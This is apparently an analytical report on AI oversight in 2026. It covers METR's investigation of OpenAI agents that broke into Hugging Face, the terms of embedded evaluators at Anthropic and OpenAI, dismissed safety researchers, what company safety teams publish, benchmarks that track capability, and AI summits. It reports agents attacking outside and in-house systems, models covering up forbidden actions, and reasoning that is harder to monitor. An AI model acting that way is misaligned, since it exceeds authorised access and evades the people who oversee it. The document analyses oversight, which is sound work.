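The investigation was originally planned for two days at the end of July. OpenAI gave the team about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR asked how OpenAI had chosen them and pointed out gaps. OpenAI then invited the team back twice in August and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. OpenAI's cooperation greatly improved the investigation, as METR acknowledged.

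OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, excluding earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's plans for fixing the problem. The seven questions METR had to answer did not include why OpenAI took until 19 July to notice.

METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. OpenAI also limited METR to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR said the report noted any other removals that were important to its conclusions. It also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its findings, but readers can't tell how much harsher the report would have been without that worry.

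Three people could not read more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, in six days, so they gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had lied.

The Decoder reports that METR now also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Searching the training data would have helped to show whether OpenAI could have foreseen the hack.

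### The promises of September

In an essay on 12 September that called for slower AI development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow, and promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September President Trump presented the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six companies voluntarily pledged to work with outside evaluators. He praised the executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC.

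Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to infer much from tests of a finished model about how it will behave outside the settings tested. Embedding evaluators in a company doesn't solve this problem, but it gives them other evidence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch a model change during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to employees. If a safeguard fails a test, for example, an embedded evaluator might also find out that engineers had warned about it months earlier and that a manager had overruled them.

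Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report their findings or who should pay them. An evaluator that reports only to management can get faults fixed, but it can't tell the public when management ignores those faults.

### Anthropic hires a business partner

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, would try to make Claude misbehave, test its safeguards and assess its alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years building up this kind of work.

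Anthropic argued that Accenture knows how businesses use AI and would bring that knowledge to the tests. Although Anthropic prefers pooled or government funding in the long term, it would pay Accenture directly because the work was important and urgent. The deal is not exclusive, so Anthropic can use other evaluators and Accenture can work for other developers.

On the same day, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what would make an embedded evaluator independent. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* quotes the letter's minimum conditions: AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, payment should not depend on the findings, and the evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the company.

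Accenture clearly fails the last condition. Under a partnership that Anthropic (2025) announced in December 2025, it set up a business group dedicated to Claude and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use the model. Their job is to help large companies use Claude.

If Faculty announced that Claude was unsafe, it would be criticising a product that its parent company, Accenture, recommends to clients. This is probably a bigger problem than the size of the fee, since Accenture has yearly revenue of about $70 billion and could afford to lose an evaluation contract far more easily than a small nonprofit could. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had agreed a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Selling both companies' models makes Accenture less dependent on either, but it still needs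 its clients to trust AI.

Urgency explains why Anthropic itself paid for the work, but not why it gave the work to a business partner. Faculty has relevant experience testing models for other leading AI companies, and Anthropic may have found few firms that could supply enough people quickly. Anthropic could still have published rules to separate Faculty's evaluators from the consultants who sell Claude.

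### OpenAI fires three safety researchers

Embedded evaluators need employees willing to talk to them. Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, where Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The three fired employees accused OpenAI of using pretexts to punish them for speaking up about safety or working with outsiders, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. OpenAI replied that all three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it remained committed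 to outside evaluation.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* later reported much of the background. On 1 September the news site The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the story confused. The subject was commercially sensitive, and it also mattered for safety because researchers read a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour. METR had relied on this reasoning to reconstruct the hack, and Balesni had been urging OpenAI to commit to keeping it visible.

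OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to talk to an outside researcher. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source and says he never gives confidential information to reporters. METR has since hired him.

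Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages as a reason for firing them. OpenAI says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the newspaper that the access itself was not the problem, so the company's complaint against her is unclear.

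The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute over whether any of the three passed on confidential information, or whether OpenAI would have fired less outspoken employees for the same conduct. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI has good reason to protect its model designs, and employees who delete messages to an outsider make their innocence harder to prove. But Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt, and Korbak's job required him to talk to Greenblatt about the hack.

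The dismissals can discourage other employees, whatever the reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns. He wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules seem sensible even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, since they would also protect its secrets.

### What evaluators may see and publish

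Anthropic went some way towards such rules on 15 October, when it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It told staff to share information with them, except in certain categories such as the design of its models. Customer data and legally privileged documents are also off limits.

The negotiations had been difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. But Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted material. These terms are much better than the ones METR had at OpenAI in the summer.

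Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

1. The evaluator carries out a narrow investigation and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started here, with a review of the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

2. The evaluator sees more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that it can challenge in public.

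3. The evaluator has access much like an employee's and similar rights to publish. METR is in this tier.

Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its review. Starting small is reasonable when a company is sharing secrets with people it doesn't know well, but the prospect of more access also gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic, even if no money is involved. An outside scale might help, because if companies adopted it, customers could compare the scrutiny each one had accepted. AVERI, a research institute led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, had already defined four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

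OpenAI signed its agreements with four assessors on 16 November, and they are narrower than Anthropic's deal with METR.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | One training run at first, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
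| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks at first, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo has published its terms in the most detail. OpenAI can redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot redact a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can ask OpenAI to approve others. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

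Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or separate proof, such as the system's records, to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal. This rule keeps rumours out of the reports and makes a refusal somewhat embarrassing. The approved list is harder to defend. An employee who isn't on it can't raise a serious concern with Apollo without the company finding out, which is a strong reason to keep quiet after the October dismissals.

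None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected to this in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), and Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

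Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work. He also noted that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The accord is much easier to satisfy than the promise, since a company can work with an outside evaluator without treating the evaluator like an employee.

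### Would licensed assessors be more independent?

All these arrangements depend on contracts that a company can decline to renew. Fathom, an American nonprofit, has proposed that governments license independent verification organisations instead. Public officials would set the safety goals, and the organisations would work out how to test for them. A developer that passed would get some legal protection if someone later sued it over harm caused by its AI. Fathom hopes that specialised private bodies would keep up with the technology better than a government department could.

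A government could use licences to fix some of the problems of autumn 2026. It could refuse to license assessors to check companies whose products they also sell, which would rule out Accenture's work at Anthropic. It could also require companies to allow confidential interviews with any employee, and revoke the licences of assessors that repeatedly miss serious faults.

The main objection is that developers might still choose and pay their assessors, and the promise of legal protection would make a lenient verdict more valuable. It would be safer for the government to assign assessors and pay them from a fee charged to all developers.

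California's voluntary framework doesn't go that far. The yearly audits in Illinois will at least be compulsory.

State governments also have powers that no evaluator has. California sued OpenAI in the week of the company's November announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face hack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, California can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that the company's own assessors are not allowed to read.

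## What company safety teams study and publish

AI companies employ many of the people who study AI safety, so their choice of topics affects which dangers people understand. Outside evaluators and courts can uncover research that a company kept to itself, but only if the company did the research in the first place. Counts of published papers show that companies favour some safety topics over others, but can't alone show whether profit is the reason.

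### The topics companies choose

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. It includes technical work on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents, and excludes research on systems already in use.

| Approach | Papers |
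|---|---|
| Human feedback: better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability: working out how a model reasons from its internal activity | 19 |
| Robustness: keeping a model reliable when inputs are unusual or hostile | 10 |
| Safety evaluations: testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking: measuring and reducing it | 3 |
| Honesty: getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
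| Safety by design: alternatives to today's methods of building AI | 2 |
| Unlearning: removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms: building flawed models on purpose in order to study them | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety: risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Control: using a model safely even if it is trying to misbehave | 0 |

Delaney and colleagues explain the pattern by whether a technique improves a company's reputation, helps it satisfy regulators or makes its product more useful. Training on human feedback does all three. It makes a chatbot less likely to insult customers or explain how to commit a crime, and above all it makes the chatbot much more helpful.

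By the same standards, a company has little to gain from studying model organisms. Deliberately building a deceptive model may alarm the public and encourage new rules. If the company later sells a product with a flaw it had already demonstrated, a court may be more likely to find it negligent. Each company also has less reason to study multi-agent safety, because when several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whom to blame.

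These incentives could explain most of the counts, but nobody has tested that explanation. They explain the interpretability count less well, because interpretability's commercial benefits are indirect. Most of the interpretability papers came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than profit does. Their search rules missed some relevant work, such as Melting Pot, DeepMind's set of tests for cooperation among AI agents.

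They expected companies to keep neglecting model organisms and multi-agent safety. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* now describes tests of whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap used model organisms to develop ways of finding hidden behaviour in a model, as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Two examples can't show how much work companies now do on either topic, but OpenAI has an obvious reason to care about multi-agent safety after its own agents worked together to attack Hugging Face. An accident like that can very quickly give commercial value to a safety topic that had little before.

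### Harm from products already in use

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared companies with universities using 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

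A keyword search picked out papers whose title or abstract contained a word such as "safety", "bias" or "testing". An OpenAI language model then narrowed the results to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sorted each into one of eight categories. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got credit for half a paper.

By this count, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so the companies were not neglecting safety in general. They concentrated on alignment and on testing, mostly before a model's release. Universities produced most of the papers on ethics and bias.

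Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for eight subjects where AI could harm people once it is in use. It matched only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities', a small difference. These are shares of all generative AI papers, not just safety papers.

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations and coding errors | 16 | 8 |
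| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 5 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Audits, disclosure and standards | 5 | 4 |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 3 | 4 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Relative to their total output, companies published twice as much as universities did on hallucinations and coding errors, which paying customers notice. They published a third as much as universities did on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. This pattern would fit with profit influencing the choice of topics.

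The rest of the table supports this explanation less well. Flattery and persuasion may keep people using a chatbot, so a company has a reason to avoid studying them, but universities published just as little. Nobody in the sample had studied addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. Companies have also published unfavourable findings about flattery. Anthropic researchers found that people, and the models trained to predict people's preferences, sometimes favour a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one.

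The gap in medicine may have little to do with safety. Only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research, and universities work with hospitals anyway. Several of the company figures are based on fewer than ten papers, so a few more would change them.

The data also stop in March 2025. OpenAI has since compared how its models behave in tests and in real use. Models that often reason about what a test is looking for respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. This research covers products in use, but it concerns whether models obey instructions, so it would do little to help a patient who gets bad medical advice from an obedient chatbot.

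### When a higher safety score only means a more capable model

Counting papers can't show whether the research makes AI safer. Ren and colleagues devised a way to check whether a safety test measures anything besides general ability.

1. They scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and medicine.
2. They put every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
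3. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. A model's total on that combination is its capability score. This one number captured about 71% of the variation among the chat models.
4. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result, Spearman's correlation, is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

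The following example uses invented scores for five models, two ability tests and two safety tests.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Honesty quiz | Resisting misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1 | 45 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| D | 70 | 40 | 1 | 60 | 35 |
| E | 80 | 50 | 2 | 75 | 55 |

Model A is 1.41 standard deviations below average on both ability tests. Each test gets a weight of 0.71, so A's capability score is 2 × 0.71 × (−1.41), or about −2.

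With five models, Spearman's correlation is 1 − 6S/120, where S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. On the honesty quiz, only B and C swap places, each moving by one rank, so S is 2 and the correlation is 0.9. On resisting misuse, the ranks differ by 3, 0, 2, 3 and 2, so S is 26 and the correlation is −0.3.

A company that replaces model D with model E could advertise a 15-point gain in honesty, even though quiz scores mostly reflect general ability. If a new training method then raised E's score from 75 to 85 without improving its knowledge or mathematics, those 10 points would be much better evidence of progress on honesty.

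Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety tests they examined closely tracked general ability. They classed correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
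| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists tricks meant to get harmful answers | −31% |
| Sycophancy | It avoids repeating the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

The negative results matter as much as the high ones because they show that a company can't assume general progress will make its AI safer. More capable chat models were more likely to flatter users and contained more information about weapons.

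The study gives one example of a company using an unsuitable test. Google DeepMind reported a model's results on a set of questions about bias as a safety measure, although the questions' creators had included them only for comparison. But Ren and colleagues did not compare companies with universities, and they also blame researchers who describe ordinary work as safety research to please grantmakers, and readers who assume that anything from a safety team must be about safety.

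Their method has limits, because a test that tracks ability across different models can still be useful for comparing two training methods on the same model. For example, the Brier score rewards a model for both accuracy and realistic confidence. Its correlation with accuracy across language models was 95.5%, but it can still show which of two methods makes one model's confidence more realistic. Ren and colleagues accept this but argue that researchers tend to stop holding the model fixed once a test becomes popular.

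A high correlation could also arise because the richest companies train the most capable models and spend the most on safety, in which case even a perfect safety test would correlate with capability.

A low or negative correlation with capability does not guarantee that a benchmark score is reliable either. Ren and colleagues thought WMDP was not prone to safety-washing, because more capable models do worse on it. Shone and Dunlap later examined public models that developers had trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the dangerous knowledge rather than remove it. A company could therefore report an excellent score for a model that still contains that knowledge.

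### What companies keep to themselves

All these studies depend on what companies publish, and companies have several reasons to publish less than they know. Publishing can give away a commercial advantage or help a foreign government. Attackers can also learn from robustness research how to get around a safeguard, so Delaney and colleagues suspect that companies do more of it than the ten published papers suggest. Some researchers also don't want the trouble of writing a paper.

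Google DeepMind published noticeably fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues cite a press report that it may be withholding research for competitive reasons. They also point out that DeepMind now has a product, Gemini, to develop. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, so company secrecy can't explain the whole decline.

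By late 2026, secrecy affected even research on the speed of AI progress. METR estimated that Anthropic's rate of improvement had nearly doubled in a year, and that much of the increase came from the company's use of its own models. According to the Russian-language article *Anthropic отложила обучение своей следующей ИИ-модели* (2026), Anthropic withheld most of the material behind the estimate as commercially sensitive. The public therefore had little chance to check it.

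Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic also plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. This is partly a safety measure, but it may make it harder for safety researchers to learn about new designs early. Early knowledge matters because a model's design can affect how easy it is to monitor. Anthropic says it assesses this effect before it uses a significant new algorithm in training.

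Records of how people use AI products are even harder for outsiders to get. Strauss and colleagues propose giving verified academics limited samples, giving accredited auditors deeper access under confidentiality agreements, and letting regulators demand whatever they need. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because the records they share could otherwise be used as evidence in lawsuits against them.

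### Company influence on university research

Universities could fill the gaps, but they have their own ties to the companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, compares technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. In the computer science departments of four leading universities, they found that more than half of the academics whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the conflict of interest was, but not whether the money changed anyone's conclusions.

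Industry jobs may influence academics as much as industry grants do. Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A professor whose students hope to work at Google has a reason to stay on good terms with the company even without a grant from it.

Strauss and colleagues write that when companies give academics access through partnerships, they usually restrict it tightly and require company approval before publication. The power to veto a paper gives a company more control over its content than funding alone does. But Strauss and colleagues were surprised by how few papers the companies and universities in their sample had written together, so such partnerships can't directly account for much of the universities' output.

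Companies can also steer outside research without funding it through grants. More than a thousand teams entered a Google DeepMind competition for new unlearning techniques. The companies' papers on generative AI received an average of 78 citations, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. Academics who build on widely cited work may therefore study the topics companies favour without being pressured to.

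### Profit, tools, secrecy and belief

Four explanations could account for what companies publish, and they have different implications for anyone who wants to fill the gaps.

Companies publish so much on human feedback and hallucinations because this research is profitable. The profit motive may also explain why they are silent on some other subjects. Families have sued Character.AI over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. A company that published a study of similar conversations on its own product could help future plaintiffs sue it.

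Companies also have unreleased models and far more computing power than universities, so it makes sense for them to specialise in alignment and pre-release testing. But overall they publish less than universities about products in use, even though they have the best records of how people use their products, so their resources alone don't explain what they publish.

A company that publishes little on a topic may be keeping its research secret rather than neglecting the topic. It could study medical errors thoroughly, fix what it finds and never write a paper. Counting papers can't rule this out, but an evaluator embedded in the company could compare its internal research with what it publishes.

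Researchers' own beliefs could produce much of the pattern without commercial pressure. People who fear that AI will turn against humanity tend to study the model itself rather than the products built on it, and many donors to safety nonprofits share their fear. Strauss and colleagues blame this outlook as well as profit. Because their own priorities are different, they see the small share of papers on products in use (4%) as a serious gap, but a researcher who expects a catastrophe might think it is about right.

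The evidence that profit influences what companies study is strongest on hallucinations and misinformation, where companies and universities differ most clearly. It is much weaker on catastrophic risk, where nonprofits with no products to sell often choose the same topics as companies. A better test would follow researchers who move from a university to a company. If their topics changed soon after the move, their beliefs would be unlikely to explain the change.

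### Anthropic's interpretability team changes its priorities

For years Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to explain fully how neural networks work, but on 3 December 2026 it announced that this was no longer its main focus. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

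One of the team's reasons is that models' written reasoning may become less revealing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers therefore need tools that read a model's internal activity directly. Another reason is that investigators want to know what Claude and other models were "thinking" when they attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

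The change partly fits the profit explanation. A company that sells AI agents needs to catch them misbehaving, and research that pays off within 18 months is easier to justify to investors than research that may never pay off.

But the old approach also had scientific problems. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that methods developed on very simple models failed on real ones, and that different teams got different results from the same model. For practical tasks such as detecting lies, simpler techniques generally worked at least as well.

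Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar change a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested. Two competitors might make the same change because they face the same commercial pressure or because they learned the same scientific lesson.

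The scientific reasons and the recent incidents seem enough to explain Anthropic's decision without a profit motive. Lindsey also says the team aims to explain misalignment clearly to the public, and a company interested only in sales would probably prefer to say less about its product's misbehavior.

The decision may still prove to be a mistake. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers, himself included, gave up on understanding networks directly because they misread the early evidence. They had found almost no understandable neurons in the last layer of an old image model, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, he found that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that benefits if people share his optimism. But Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic are still working on the question,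 and they also argue that individual neurons in language models are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

Universities could take over more of the long-term work, because researchers can improve interpretability techniques without using the largest models.

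## Conferences and summits: sponsors, recruiters and agendas

Companies influence which AI risks people discuss, as well as which ones researchers study. They sponsor academic conferences, send recruiters to community events and attend the summits where governments negotiate statements about AI. The summits have changed the most. In November 2023 about 100 people met in England to discuss catastrophic risks. In February 2026 about 600,000 people attended a summit in New Delhi where companies pledged very large investments, and the governments' joint statement did not contain the word "risk".

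### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Attendance | Severe risk in the programme | Severe risk in the governments' statement | Investment and trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | About 100 people | The main subject | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" | One panel on AI's benefits |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders by video, ministers in person | Part of one goal in three | Weapons, and AI that evades human oversight | Innovation becomes a goal |
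| Paris, February 2025 | World leaders, plus more than 6,000 people expected at a Business Day | Part of one theme in five | A paragraph on safety that names only risks to "information integrity" | €109 billion announced |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 600,000 people | Part of one theme in seven | None | More than $200 billion expected, and a public exhibition |

The UK limited attendance at the first summit because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). The official programme in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists eight roundtables on the first day, including three on misuse, sudden leaps in what AI can do, and loss of control. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries, including the United States and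 China, and the European Union accepted that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm.

South Korea and the UK co-hosted the next summit. They dropped "safety" from its name and made innovation and inclusivity goals equal to safety. But ministers also described severe risks more precisely than governments had at Bletchley. In a statement reproduced in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they warned of AI that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, or that could escape oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They hoped to have proposals for danger thresholds ready before the Paris summit. Sixteen companies also signed their safety commitments in Seoul, so broadening the agenda did not have to mean dropping severe risks.

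France called its Paris event the AI Action Summit and chose five themes, which the French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists as public service, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. The agenda did not mention the possibility that people could lose control of AI. On the eve of the summit, President Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI, including €30 billion to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, according to Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit* (2025). On the second day, start-ups and investors gathered across town for Business Day. France Digitale, one of the organisers, told investors in its invitation, *Business Day*, to "Stop your quest for the next AI gem" and find it there.

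Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who was in Paris, writes in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that organisations presented company safety frameworks and new security threats in hotels around the city, because the summit had no place for them. Delegates discussed the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley process, in a back room.

India's summit moved further in the same direction. The word "risk" appears more than 15 times in the Bletchley Declaration, but "risk", "safety" and "harm" do not appear in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). In its paragraph on secure and trusted AI, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

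In *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, Nolan (2026) reports that leading AI companies promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in neglected languages and cultures. Both promises are useful, but a model that works well in Hindi is also easier to sell in India, which Anthropic had just named as its second-largest market.

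The Indian government expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. The two biggest pledges were $110 billion from Reliance over seven years and $100 billion from Adani until 2035, so much of that money may arrive later or not at all. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic meeting. The attendance figures exaggerate the change, though, because Bletchley was a closed meeting and New Delhi had an exhibition that more than 500,000 people visited, according to News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026).

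### Why the agenda changed

The summit organisers wanted to involve more countries and discuss how AI could benefit them. Before the Seoul summit, South Korea's science minister hoped for cooperation on innovation and inclusion as well as safety, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*. Anne Bouverot, who organised the Paris summit as Macron's envoy, did not want to spend the time "talking only about the risks", according to The News International's *Experts warn of AI loss of control, urge regulation*. She also saw no evidence yet that AI could escape human control. Macron's office warned that much of the world might feel abandoned if it had to watch a few countries lead.

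Participation in the summits widened. More than 800 people helped to prepare the Paris summit, and 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed the New Delhi text when India released it. A text that needs that many signatures, including both America's and China's, will probably be vague. The Seoul leaders' declaration had only 11 signatories, not including China, which did sign in Paris, as *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) notes.

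Some researchers with no start-ups to promote also welcomed the change. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who attended Bletchley, called its focus on existential risk "really problematic" because it drew attention away from harms that AI was already causing. Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* argues that politicians adopted the vague term "AI safety" because they were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction and afraid to dismiss them. But if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that delegates in Paris hardly discussed present harms either, concern about those harms can't fully explain what happened there.

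Safety advocates suspected France of commercial motives. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, said before the summit that France seemed to be turning it into a "French industry fair". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought France was signalling to companies that it would place no obligations on them. Their suspicion was reasonable, because the French government and the country's leading AI company, Mistral, had both lobbied for softer European rules.

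Pouget (2024) reports in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that a French government commission co-chaired by Bouverot had largely dismissed catastrophic risk as hype. The commission feared that rules based on such risks would keep newcomers out and leave AI in the hands of a few American companies. Pouget found this message appealing, but warned that France would have to convince other countries that it was not simply protecting its own AI companies.

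Company attendance alone can't explain the shift. The UK government listed 40 industry organisations at Bletchley alongside 46 from universities and civil society, but the summit was mainly about severe risk. In Seoul, eleven private-sector organisations joined the leaders' session, according to ANKASAM's *World Leaders Adopt Seoul Declaration at AI Seoul Summit*, and ministers wrote the most detailed warnings of the four summits.

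The governments' own priorities changed more. In Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The United States then refused to sign, as did the UK, which complained that the text did not deal properly with national security. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*, Rob Reich describes the summit as a turn towards opportunity and national self-interest. That is probably the best explanation for the change. Governments began to want AI investment more than they feared AI, and companies benefited without having to take over the agenda.

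### Should safety advocates try to win the summits back?

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), written before the Paris summit, recommends keeping advanced AI as the summits' only theme, or at least a core track. The early summits are a good argument for this focus, since they led to the International AI Safety Report and encouraged several countries to set up AI safety institutes.

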